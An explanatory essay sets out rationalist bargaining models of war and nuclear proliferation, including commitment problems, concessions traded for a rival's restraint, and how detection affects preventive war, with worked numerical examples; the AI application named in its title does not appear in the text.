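# Buying off a rival's weapons program through concessions: nuclear bargains and their application to frontier AI

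## What does it mean to buy off a weapons program?

Buying off a weapons program means giving a state something it values so that it does not build a weapon it could build. The practice is mainly associated with nuclear weapons. A government whose rival is close to building one can attack the rival's facilities, accept the weapon and adjust to a stronger neighbour, or threaten sanctions or force and hope the rival gives way. It can also offer the rival concessions in return for stopping the program.

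The United States tried to buy off North Korea's nuclear weapons program with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. The United States promised fuel oil and two civilian power reactors, and North Korea froze the plants that could have produced plutonium for bombs. The agreement broke down in the early 2000s, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, says that for almost a decade the deal restrained a state that was very close to having a bomb.

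To buy off a weapons program, one state offers concessions to another, the potential builder, which could make the weapon and agrees not to. A concession is anything of value given for restraint, such as money, trade, technology, territory, relief from sanctions or a promise of protection. The potential builder could accept the concessions and build the weapon anyway, since nobody can enforce promises between states. Formal work on nuclear bargains studies whether it will do so, using tools from a theory about the causes of war.

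### Why fighting leaves something to bargain over

Even the winner of a war loses something by fighting. The political scientist James Fearon built his theory on that fact. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two sides who know they will both lose something by fighting don't agree beforehand on terms they both prefer to war.

His example has two states dividing $100. Either can instead start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. More generally, let the whole prize be worth 1, let state A win a war with probability p, and let the war cost the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>. Both then prefer peace if A's share is between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>.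 The width of that range is the sum of the two costs and doesn't depend on goodwill.

The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that leaders are not risk-seeking, and that the prize is divisible. The third assumption looks the weakest, since a throne or a holy city cannot be divided. Fearon replies that states can usually balance a lopsided settlement with cash or a concession on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even two states with a truly indivisible prize could draw lots for it at the odds a war would give them, and both would save the cost of fighting. They don't do this because the loser of the draw could still fight.

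So to explain a war between level-headed governments, we have to explain why they missed the better deal. Fearon finds two explanations persuasive. The first is that governments hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, because bluffing can win better terms, and they may then misjudge each other and ask for too much. The second is a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal, but at least one will later have reason to break it and nobody can force it to comply. Powell thinks that scholars have relied too heavily on the first explanation. In 1939, the British government became surer of Hitler's aims, which made it surer that it would not satisfy them and brought war closer.

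### A power shift that no present offer can cover

Commitment problems are worst when one side is about to grow much stronger. Suppose two states share $100 a year for two years. A war in either year costs each state $20 and gives the winner everything from then on. The declining state would have a 90 percent chance of beating the rising state this year, but only a 20 percent chance next year.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 90 percent of $200, less the $20 cost of fighting, or $160. The rising state can expect 10 percent of $200, less the same $20, or $0. Because war would destroy $40 in total, many deals would leave both states better off, such as one that gives the declining state $90 and the rising state $10 each year.

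But the rising state will not keep to that split. In the second year it can get $60 by fighting (80 percent of $100, less $20), so it has no reason to settle for $10. That leaves the declining state with at most $40 that year. Even if the rising state hands over the entire $100 in the first year, the declining state gets at most $140 in total, which is less than the $160 it can expect from attacking immediately.

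| | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | $160 | $0 |
| A promised split of $90 and $10 in both years | $180 | $20 |
| The most the rising state can credibly give up | $140 | $60 |

In Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the amount one side can secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side has received the value of its war option. In the example, the rising state's war option grows from $0 to $60, which exceeds the surplus of $40. If its chances of winning had grown only to 50 percent, it could have secured just $30 by force in the second year. The declining state could then have kept up to $70 of that year's money, and peace would have given it up to $170, more than the $160 from war. Bargaining can therefore work during a small or slow shift in power,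 but it can fail when the shift is large and rapid.

Fearon's own model runs for an unlimited number of periods. The rising state wins with probability p<sub>1</sub> now and p<sub>2</sub> ever after, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values the next period against the present one. The declining state attacks when

δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)².

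For patient states, δ is close to 1, so the right-hand side is close to 0 and even a modest shift is enough for war. This result depends largely on the assumption that a state bears the losses of war once but enjoys the gains of victory forever. Powell instead lets war destroy a fraction d of the goods in every period that follows. For very patient states, his condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the change in the probability of winning. If a war would permanently destroy a fifth of the goods, preventive war is worthwhile only if the shift exceeds 25 percentage points.

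In this theory, a preventive war is an attack made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It can happen even if neither side is greedy or misjudges the other. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is strong, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders watched Russia's military power grow. A stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans and endanger the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russian leaders might gladly have promised restraint to avoid being attacked, but Austria could not have held them to it later. Fearon claims only that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

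### When the shift is a decision

In these examples power shifts on its own, as it does when one economy outgrows another. But a government has to decide to build a bomb, pay for the plants and engineers, and wait for the result, so the two sides can bargain over the future shift in power. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state may gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, because it can avoid an attack by doing so. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Under that practice, a state that had won territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too.

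A nuclear bargain also reverses who makes the concessions. In the two-year example, the rising state has to make them, because it is weak now and wants to reach the second year intact. In a nuclear bargain, the state that would lose from the shift in power makes them, and keeps making them. The potential builder gets part of what the bomb would have won for it and saves the expense of building one. The political scientist William Spaniel calls such a deal a butter-for-bombs agreement. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, identifies the surprising part as the claim that a potential builder can credibly promise to honour the deal. It is less surprising that a worried state might offer one.

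The cost of building weapons helps the two sides reach a deal because it gives them another waste to avoid besides war. The commitment problem remains, because the potential builder may accept the concessions and build in secret, and the other state may withdraw them once the builder has dismantled its plants.

Some concessions themselves shift power to the state that receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, and the Winter War followed. According to Fearon, a main reason they refused was that they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Fuel oil carries less of this danger than strategic territory. A reactor is a harder case because it also gives a country nuclear experience.

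### Latency, promises and the treaty

A state has latency if it can build a weapon but has not built one. A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, so researchers often identify latent states by looking for the plants that make it. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of how latency affects cooperation with the United States, treats a state as latent if it can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. Breakout time is how long such a state would need to go from its permitted activities to a weapon. A nuclear reversal is a state's decision to stop a weapons program or give up what the program has produced.

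These deals can involve two kinds of promise, assurances and security guarantees. An assurance is a promise that a state will not be punished or face new demands after it complies. Threats depend on assurances as much as payments do. *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that a government has little incentive to change course if it expects sanctions whatever it does, however much they hurt. A security guarantee is a promise to defend a state (a positive guarantee) or not to attack it (a negative one). It can be a concession in its own right, and unlike money, it directly addresses the fear that may have led the state to want a bomb.

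The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which shapes most nuclear bargaining, is itself an exchange. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. According to The Straits Times' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, it recognises as nuclear-armed the five states that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to pass on their weapons and to take steps towards giving them up. The other members renounce the bomb but keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspects their nuclear sites.

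India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, and Israel neither confirms nor denies having them. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003. Any member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, so a state that makes concessions and relies on the treaty alone may get only three months' warning before its rival's commitment ends. Iran was still a member in November 2026, when its Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Six months earlier, the members' periodic review of the treaty had ended without agreement for the third time in a row, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation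 treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

Because the treaty protects civilian nuclear work, a member can openly make a lot of progress toward a weapon. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan, 2010) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, who as head of the IAEA in 2006 spoke of "virtual nuclear weapon States" whose enrichment or reprocessing plants put them very close to having a bomb.

### Many could, few did

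In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that there might be 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* counts ten states that have acquired the bomb, seven in the early Cold War, two in the late Cold War and one since. One of the ten later gave up its weapons.

Estimates of how many countries could have built nuclear weapons depend on how capability is measured. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries had nuclear latency, meaning enrichment or reprocessing plants, at some time between 1939 and 2012. Greenpeace, in a statement quoted by Sagan, claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within months. Spaniel (2019), in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?*, writes that more than five times as many states can develop nuclear weapons as have developed them, which implies at least 45 capable states. He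 counts "nuclear-proficient" countries, evidently a broader class than those with enrichment or reprocessing plants. Any such count involves judgment, and Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, criticize earlier measures for treating every sign of nuclear skill as equally informative and ignoring measurement error.

Spaniel attributes the gap to agreements. The raw numbers don't establish this, because a list of states able to build a bomb will include some that never wanted one and needed no concessions. The states that began pursuing a bomb and then stopped are a better test. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty at 50* (2018), from the risk-analysis firm RANE, puts their number at about 20, and some of those may have stopped for reasons largely unrelated to concessions. Even the Duck of Minerva post, which is favorable to Spaniel's theory, does not present these deals as the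 main reason so few states have nuclear weapons.

Spaniel at first doubted that concessions could stop a weapons program. In the acknowledgments to *Bargaining over the Bomb*, he recalls watching President Obama urge Iran in 2009 to accept concessions in return for ending its nuclear program. He set out to write a paper showing that power politics would make any such offer fail, but his own mathematics proved him wrong. He was left with the opposite puzzle of why any state builds a weapon if concessions can take its place.

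## Why do bargaining models predict that a deal can replace the weapon?

Spaniel expected nuclear deals to fail because strong states make concessions to states that have power, so a government that gives up its weapons program should also lose its claim to concessions.

That reasoning leaves out the fact that a state that agrees not to build keeps its engineers, money and knowledge, so it can usually start again if the payments stop. Spaniel (2019) models how two states bargain over a weapon that doesn't exist yet in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, the third chapter of his book.

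### The moves of the game

The two states disagree over something of value, such as territory or influence, which need not have any connection with the weapons program. The value of this prize is 1 in each period, and a period can stand for a year. Every year the states go through the same moves:

1. The paying state offers the potential builder a share of that year's prize.
2. The builder accepts the share, goes to war, or pays the cost of building the weapon.
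3. If the builder starts to build, the paying state sees this and decides whether to attack before the weapon is ready.
4. If the paying state doesn't attack, the builder has the weapon from the next year on, and the two sides bargain again with the odds of war changed in the builder's favour.

If the builder accepts the offer, the same round repeats the next year, with no final year. This matters because a builder that knew it was receiving its last concession would have no later ones to lose by building the weapon.

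In two of the three outcomes Spaniel finds, the opposing state gives the builder nothing for holding back. In the first, the opposing state would rather fight than live with an armed rival. The builder knows that starting work would bring an attack, so it doesn't start. In the second, the weapon costs more than it could ever win back, so the builder has no use for it even if no one threatens to attack.

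Concessions occur between these extremes, when the builder would gain by arming but the other state would rather tolerate the weapon than go to war over it. The other state then immediately offers concessions in proportion to what the weapon would be worth to the builder. The builder accepts them right away, so it does not build the weapon and there is no war.

Even on Spaniel's theory, many of the states that could build a bomb but haven't never received concessions for holding back. Some fear an attack, and others find the project too expensive. When a state does build a bomb, scholars have to explain why bargaining failed, according to *Bargaining over Proliferation*, Spaniel's teaching page on the subject at Game Theory 101.

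### What restraint costs

The formula and figures below illustrate how much the paying state must offer in the middle case. They come from a simple version of the game, not from Spaniel's chapter. In it, a war settles the whole prize for good, and its cost counts as a loss in every later year. The builder pays for the weapon once and keeps the current year's share while it builds. The paying state makes all the offers.

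Once the builder has the weapon, it would win a war with probability q, at a cost c to itself. War is then worth q − c a year to it, and the paying state offers exactly that much to keep the peace.

Now go back to a year in which the weapon doesn't exist. Let x be the share on offer, k the cost of building, and d the discount factor (Fearon's δ). If the builder accepts x every year, the total is worth

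x / (1 − d).

If it builds, it keeps x this year, pays k, and gets q − c in every later year:

x − k + d(q − c) / (1 − d).

The builder prefers to go without the weapon when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

x ≥ q − c − k(1 − d)/d.

The right-hand side is the least the builder will accept in return for not building. It equals what the weapon would win for the builder, q − c, minus the building cost spread over the years it would have had the weapon. The building cost is subtracted because the builder saves that money by not building, and the state making the concessions can keep the saving by offering less.

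Suppose the builder has a 0.3 chance of winning a war without the weapon and a 0.6 chance with it. War would cost the builder 0.1 and the paying state 0.2. Let d be 0.9 and k be 1, so the weapon costs as much as the entire prize is worth in one year. The price of restraint is then 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.11, or about 0.39.

If the builder could not build the weapon, it would get 0.2, which is what it could expect from fighting unarmed (0.3 less 0.1). Its ability to build therefore gets it an extra 0.19 a year, and only this extra amount is given in exchange for restraint.

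The paying state does best by making the deal, which lets it keep about 0.61 of the prize. If it gave the builder nothing and let it arm, it would have the whole prize for one year and half of it in every later year, which averages 0.55 when later years count for less. Attacking would bring it only 0.5 (a 0.7 chance of winning, less the cost of 0.2). It would keep 0.8 if its rival couldn't build the weapon at all, but it can't choose that.

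The entire gain from the deal is the money saved by not building the weapon. If the paying state gave nothing, the builder would average 0.35 a year after paying for the weapon, and the two states together would have 0.90, compared with 1 under the deal. The difference of 0.10 is the yearly equivalent of the building cost. The deal gives 0.06 of it to the paying state and 0.04 to the builder.

The state making concessions would give up a share of as much as 0.45 before it preferred to let the builder arm, so any share from 0.39 to 0.45 could support an agreement. In this version of the model, the agreed share is at the bottom of that range because only the conceding state makes offers. A builder with more say in the negotiations could hold out for a larger share.

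### Changing one number at a time

The table shows the effect of changing one number in the example while holding the others fixed. The two right-hand columns give each side's yearly average after the builder pays for any weapon it builds.

| Change | What happens | Builder | Paying state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The paying state buys restraint | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Building costs 3 | The builder doesn't want the weapon | 0.20 | 0.80 |
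| Building costs 0.3 | The builder arms | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| War costs the paying state 0.1 | The threat of attack is enough | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The weapon raises the builder's chance only to 0.4 | The builder doesn't want the weapon | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The weapon raises the builder's chance to 0.7 | The threat of attack is enough | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When building costs 3, the formula gives a price of 0.17. The builder already gets 0.2 without a weapon, so the paying state doesn't need to offer anything more to prevent building. This is true whenever building costs more than 2.7.

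When war costs the paying state only 0.1, attacking is worth 0.6 to it, more than the 0.55 it would get by letting the builder arm. The builder expects that arming would lead to an attack, so it settles for 0.2. The paying state neither fights nor pays, and it does better than it would if it had to attack.

The last two rows show that a more powerful weapon is not always a better bargaining chip. The Duck of Minerva post makes the same point in general terms. A builder gets concessions for a weapon that would improve its position moderately. If the improvement would be slight, the other state doesn't believe that the builder would spend the money on the weapon. If it would be enormous, the other state has good reason to attack first to prevent it.

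A cheap weapon can rule out a deal, even though one might expect the paying state to offer more when the threat is easier to carry out. If building the weapon costs 0.3, the builder needs about 0.47 a year to hold back. The paying state will pay at most 0.45, about 0.02 too little, because it can average 0.55 by giving nothing and letting the builder arm.

Both would still gain from a deal at 0.44. The paying state would keep 0.56 instead of 0.55, and the builder would get 0.44 instead of the 0.42 it averages by building. They can't reach this deal because of a commitment problem again, on a small scale. The builder would accept the first payment of 0.44 and then build anyway, which would raise its average to 0.46. Arming wastes so little that no payment is both large enough to stop the builder from arming and small enough for the paying state to accept.

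How much weight this case deserves depends on the timing in the game. The paying state prefers an armed rival only because it can take the whole prize during the one year the rival spends building. In the example, it has this preference when the weapon costs less than 0.45 of one year's prize. A nuclear program that requires reactors or enrichment plants may well cost more than that, though a state that already has the plants for civilian reasons could build the weapon for much less.

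A builder can therefore gain when its own weapon becomes more expensive. When the building cost rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the outcome changes from building to a deal. The builder's average rises from 0.41 to 0.44, and the paying state's rises slightly as well. In a 2016 talk at Stanford, Spaniel made the general claim that efforts to make nuclear weapons harder to build often leave both sides better off, including the state whose options they restrict. Once the cost is high enough to produce a deal, further increases hurt the builder because they reduce the concessions it can get for not building. A potential builder would therefore like a cost just high enough that it prefers a deal, while others still believe it might build.

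A more patient rival requires a larger concession. If d is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the one-time cost of building the weapon hardly matters compared with its long-term benefits, and the concession needed for restraint rises from 0.39 to 0.49, just below the 0.5 that the rival would get by arming. A state that bargains with a very patient rival therefore has to give up nearly everything that the bomb would have won, and it saves little except the waste.

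### Why the deal enforces itself

Each state keeps its word in this game because breaking the deal would bring it no gain.

Suppose the paying state skips a payment. It keeps the whole prize for that year, but the builder responds by building, and from then on the paying state has to give up half. The paying state's average falls from 0.61 to 0.55. The builder's response is credible because it averages 0.35 from the missed payment onward whether it builds or waits for the payments to resume, so the paying state can't count on it to wait.

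The builder might instead take the money and build the weapon. It would get 0.39 this year, pay for the weapon, and get 0.5 a year afterwards. This averages 0.39 a year, the same as keeping the deal. If the deal paid slightly more, the builder would be worse off cheating.

In Spaniel's account, both sides lose a surplus if the concessions end, because the builder then spends on the weapon resources that the two could have divided. A builder that receives concessions every year doesn't grow stronger, unlike a state whose power rises by itself, so the two sides face the same bargain the next year and the same terms still suit the builder.

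The payments have to continue for the deal to work. The builder keeps the money it has already received whether or not it builds, so only the payments it expects later give it a reason to hold back. A government that pays everything at the start buys no restraint, however large the sum. Fuel oil suits such a deal better than a finished reactor does, because a supplier can deliver oil in instalments and can stop.

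The state making concessions therefore has to keep making them indefinitely. The Duck of Minerva post acknowledges that this state won't enjoy living under the threat forever, but it gets another year of the rival's restraint for each year of concessions. The weak point is the assumption that both governments will be able and willing to keep this up for decades, through elections and changes of regime.

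### Bargaining over power itself

Spaniel's model concerns a single decision to build a weapon. Some years earlier, in *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) had asked more broadly why a rising state that fears a preventive war doesn't make itself less threatening. It could abandon a weapons program, pull troops back from a border or agree to keep its navy small. Most models of war had left out this possibility.

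Chadefaux extends the standard two-period model by letting the states bargain over a stock of military resources as well as a territory. Each state's share of those resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. He proves that war never happens in this model, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

In the proof, one state can always offer to leave military resources as they are and divide the territory according to the current odds of winning a war. The other state gets at least as much from this offer as from fighting, because fighting has a cost. The state making the offer also does better than it would by fighting. The odds are the same in the next period, so neither side has become strong enough to break the bargain.

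In the earlier example of two states that share $100 a year, the split of $90 and $10 failed because the rising state could get $60 by fighting in the second year. If it instead gives up enough of its forces in the first year to keep its chance of winning at 10 percent, a war in the second year would bring it 10 percent of $100, less the $20 cost of fighting, for an expected loss of $10. It will therefore accept its $10 share, and the declining state knows this in advance.

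Chadefaux concludes that a large and rapid shift in power between two states can't by itself explain a war. Something must also have kept them from bargaining over the shift, or made such bargaining not worthwhile.

His result doesn't require anyone to offer the rising state concessions. In the example above, the rising state limits its own power because it would otherwise be attacked, much as in Spaniel's case where the threat of attack is credible. Spaniel shows how much a builder can get in concessions when an attack is not credible, and explains why it stays satisfied with them while keeping the ability to build.

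Historical cases offer some support for this prediction. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul held his country's navy to about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War, the United States announced that it would build a navy "second to none", which would have ended Britain's lead at sea. At the Washington conference of 1922, the naval powers agreed on limits instead, and carrying out the treaty meant scrapping 15 existing and 11 unfinished ships. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put the industries that had supplied the French and German armies under a common authority. Its founders wanted the German economy to recover without alarming France.

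These cases show that states do bargain over the sources of their power, but Chadefaux chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often such bargaining succeeds. He suspects that it is more common than the visible record suggests, because a government that expects to alarm its neighbours may never begin to arm, and there will be no treaty to show for it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a quiet decision not to arm looks much like a lack of interest in arming.

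### Where bargaining over power becomes costly

Chadefaux spends much of his article on the conditions under which his own result fails. Several of them bear directly on nuclear weapons.

States can't always adjust power by small amounts. Two states can agree on a ratio of warships, but a state's first nuclear weapon, an example Chadefaux mentions, may change its position all at once. A rising state may then have to choose between giving up too little to reassure its rival and giving up so much that it becomes the vulnerable one. Negotiators can reduce this problem by bargaining over the steps that lead to a bomb, such as plutonium production, which a state can limit gradually.

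Knowledge and experience are also hard to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill wins wars only in combination with material resources, which states can trade. A nuclear physicist without uranium or plutonium poses little threat. In Spaniel's model, the knowledge that survives an agreement is even useful, because it helps the builder start again if the payments stop.

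Bargaining is also harder when the concessions themselves create power. Money can pay for missiles as well as schools, and territory brings taxpayers and recruits. Chadefaux examines the extreme case, in which everything that benefits a state also strengthens it by the same amount. Fearon had earlier found that bargaining could still keep the peace in this case, but only if both states cared equally about the future. Chadefaux finds that war can occur when one state cares more about the future than the other.

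War becomes a danger when a declining state cares a great deal about the future and a rising state cares mostly about the present. The declining state wants a large share now because its current share determines its future strength. A patient rising state could agree, knowing that its growth will make up for the loss. An impatient one refuses, so the declining state prefers to fight. His example of a concession that may be too large to make is China slowing its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. He also suggests that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, but he warns that nobody can observe a government's patience directly, which makes the idea almost untestable.

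A state also needs larger concessions to disarm if it has other rivals, because disarming to satisfy one neighbour weakens it against the rest. Chadefaux models a state caught between two others, one of which is declining and wants reassurance. The middle state compares its position against the other neighbour after making concessions with its average position after a war that it might win or lose. It fights the declining neighbour if the concessions would leave it worse off by more than the costs of the war. Chadefaux calls this model highly stylised, and it leaves out alliances, which might have protected the middle state. Even so, a government that wants a bomb because of one enemy will find it hard to accept concessions from another in return for not building it.

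Leaders who sign arms agreements answer to people at home. In 1930, the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi accepted naval limits in London. Many in the army and on the right regarded this as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. A rival must also consider who might govern next, since a military faction that prized weapons for their own sake could abandon the limits its predecessors had accepted.

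### If nobody sees the builder at work

The main objection to Spaniel's baseline model is that it assumes the state offering concessions can see its rival's weapons program. The Duck of Minerva post notes that Spaniel leaves out secret programs and underground facilities for simplicity, so the conceding state knows as soon as building begins and can attack before the weapon is ready. Real governments have often had to guess whether building had begun. Chadefaux assumes even more, that both states know everything relevant about each other's strength and costs.

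Some parts of the theory depend on this assumption more than others. In the main example, the deal works without it. The builder receives 0.39 a year, which is enough that it gains nothing by arming, whether or not anyone is watching. The state making the concessions would not have attacked anyway, so the builder avoids no punishment by hiding. But that state must know what the weapon would cost and what it would be worth, because otherwise it can't tell how much to offer.

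Being able to see the work is more valuable if the weapon takes several years to build. Suppose it takes three years and the other numbers stay the same. If the paying state can see the work, it stops paying after the first year, and the builder goes two years without money before it has a weapon. A price of 0.29 is then enough to buy restraint. If the builder can hide the work, it collects payments for all three years, and the price rises to 0.36. Inspectors can therefore save the paying state money even if it does not intend to use force.

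The outcome in which a threat of attack replaces payment depends more than any other on whether the paying state can see the builder's work. Suppose war costs the paying state 0.1. If building is visible, the builder settles for 0.2 because starting work would bring an attack. If it could build unseen, it would average 0.37 by doing so, and the threat alone would no longer deter it. The paying state would then have to offer the full 0.39, almost twice as much. It would still prefer paying, but only slightly, because it would keep 0.61 by paying and get 0.60 by attacking at once.

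If war costs the paying state only 0.05, hidden building can bring back the preventive war that the model had ruled out. When the paying state can see the work, it keeps 0.8 without fighting. When it can't, it can attack immediately for 0.65, pay for restraint and keep 0.61, or let the builder arm and average 0.55. Attacking is the best option, even if the builder hasn't started to build.

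## If a deal is available, why do some states build anyway?

Spaniel gives two reasons why states build weapons even though a deal could leave both sides better off. The first is a commitment problem. A state that expects to lose its ability to build also expects the payments to stop once that ability is gone. The second is that the paying state doesn't know how easily its rival could build the weapon or how much work the rival has already done in secret, so its best offer may be one that some rivals would reject.

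### When two kinds of builder look the same

Return to the example in which the disputed prize is worth 1 a year. A capable builder, for which the weapon costs 1, wants 0.39 a year to hold back. Now suppose the rival may instead be a less capable builder, for which the weapon costs 3. That state doesn't want the weapon at such a cost and will settle for 0.2. The paying state can't tell the two apart. Asking won't help, because the less capable state would also claim to be capable. (These numbers are again only an illustration, not Spaniel's own.)

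The state making concessions can offer 0.39 of the prize, which is enough to stop either type of rival from building, and keep 0.61. Or it can offer 0.2. A less capable rival accepts 0.2 and doesn't build, so the state keeps 0.8. A capable rival takes the 0.2 and builds anyway, and the state averages 0.53 because it has to give up half the prize from the next year on. An offer between 0.2 and 0.39 would be more than the less capable rival needs but too little to stop the capable one.

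If there is a 60 percent chance that the rival is capable, the low offer gives the state making it about 0.64 on average, compared with 0.61 from the high offer. The state therefore makes the low offer, even though it thinks the rival will probably build. It makes the high offer only if it is at least 70 percent sure that the rival is capable.

If the rival does turn out to be capable, both sides end up worse off. The rival averages 0.37 instead of 0.39, and the paying state averages 0.53 instead of 0.61. A larger payment would have prevented this, but the paying state didn't want to overpay a rival that might have accepted much less.

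Doubt about past activity has the same effect. If a state facing a cost of 3 has secretly done two-thirds of the work, it has only 1 left to spend and will now want 0.39 to stop.

Spaniel's claim that a more expensive weapon can benefit both sides also holds in this setting. Suppose the capable builder's cost rises from 1.2 to 1.3. The least it will accept not to build falls to about 0.36, low enough for the paying state to stop gambling and offer that much to either rival. The capable builder's average rises from 0.350 to 0.356, and the paying state's from 0.638 to 0.644. The less capable state gains the most, from 0.2 to 0.356, although it was never going to build. The capable builder's gain is tiny and depends on the starting point, since an increase from 1 to 1.3 would have left it slightly worse off.

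### Building out of sight

A state may also be unsure whether its rival is building at all. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) centre their model on this uncertainty. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, not economic growth.

The basic game has two periods. In the first, the potential builder secretly decides whether to pay for new weapons. Its opponent detects the work with probability s and never gets a false alarm. The opponent then attacks or offers a peaceful division. If the builder paid for weapons and wasn't attacked, they are ready in the second period and it can demand more.

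Let E be the effect of arming, meaning how much more the builder could get from a war in the second period, discounted to the present. Let k be the cost of arming and W the total cost of a preventive war to both sides. In the proofs that Debs and Monteiro published online, the outcome depends on how these compare:

- If E ≤ k, the weapons aren't worth their cost, and the builder doesn't arm.
- If E is greater than k but no greater than W, the builder arms and the opponent tolerates it, because a war would cost more than it would prevent.
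- If E is greater than both, the opponent attacks whenever it detects building. The builder still holds back if (1 − s)E ≤ k, because what it could expect to gain by building undetected doesn't cover the cost.
- If E is greater than both and (1 − s)E > k, the builder sometimes arms, and the opponent sometimes attacks without any evidence.

With perfect detection, the game always ends in peace, but a state can still arm openly if its opponent would lose too much from a war.

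In the last case, neither side can act predictably. If the opponent were sure that the builder was not arming, it would never attack without evidence, so the builder would arm in secret. But if the opponent were sure that the builder was arming, it would attack, which would make arming pointless. The table applies the model's formulas to an example in which the effect of arming is 0.4, the weapons cost 0.1 and a war costs 0.2.

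| Chance of detection | Builder arms | War occurs | Share of wars against a state that wasn't arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 75% or more | Never | Never | None |

Better detection makes wars rarer, and fewer of them are mistaken, but a modest improvement can also lead a state to build weapons more often. Its rival relies more on evidence and is slower to attack without it, so building is safer for a state that escapes notice. If detection improves enough, the state stops building.

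Two periods leave no room for a deal that pays for restraint year after year, so Debs and Monteiro also study a version without an end date. In that version, an attack costs W once and keeps the builder from arming for N further periods. The opponent can instead make concessions for as long as it sees no sign of building. When both states are very patient, their condition for such a deal comes close to

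(1 − s)E ≤ W / (N + 1).

The opponent compares the yearly concession the builder needs with the cost of a war spread over the years of safety it would bring. Suppose the weapon is worth 0.3 a year and the opponent detects 90 percent of attempts to build it. The builder then needs 10 percent of 0.3, or 0.03 a year. If a war costs 0.5 and brings ten safe years, it costs 0.05 a year, so the opponent prefers the deal. If it brings twenty, it costs 0.025 a year, and the opponent prefers to attack. A larger concession can't solve this problem, because it makes attacking more attractive by comparison.

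Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the 2003 Iraq war. In their account, the United States didn't know enough to rule out a dangerous Iraqi weapons program, and it could rationally attack without proof. After the invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear weapons program. The case illustrates how a mistaken war can happen in their model, but it doesn't confirm the model, and other explanations also fit. In a reply on the Duck of Minerva blog, Spaniel argued that imperfect information can't explain the war if we treat each government as a single actor, because Saddam Hussein had taken credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, attributes the war to the cost of arming during peace, which can leave both sides worse off than fighting would.

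### A program that advances by uncertain steps

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that decides to arm has its weapon one period later. Real programs take years, and even the engineers can't say when the next step will succeed. A chapter by Coe and Muhammet Bas models this uncertainty. The state building the weapon has to complete two steps, such as enriching uranium and then designing a working bomb, and each year it has some chance of completing the next one. Its opponent occasionally learns which stage the program has reached. In their simulations, Coe and Bas assume that the opponent learns this on average between once every two years and once every ten.

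Without a deal, the builder always keeps working, since building is free in the model. If the opponent would attack a program that has reached the second stage, it watches and waits at first, then attacks when it learns that the builder has reached that stage or when it has gone so long without news that waiting seems too risky.

How fast the opponent's suspicion grows depends on which step is harder. Suppose the builder has a 30 percent chance of completing the first step each year and a 10 percent chance of completing the second. By the paper's formula, the opponent should estimate a 77 percent chance that the builder has reached the second stage after five years without news, and a 94 percent chance after ten. If the chance of completing the second step is instead 50 percent a year, the estimate never rises above 43 percent, however long the silence lasts, because a builder that had got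 past the hard first step would probably have tested a bomb by then.

An attack on this basis can be a mistake because the builder has made less progress than its opponent feared. This differs from the mistake Debs and Monteiro describe, since the builder really is working on a bomb.

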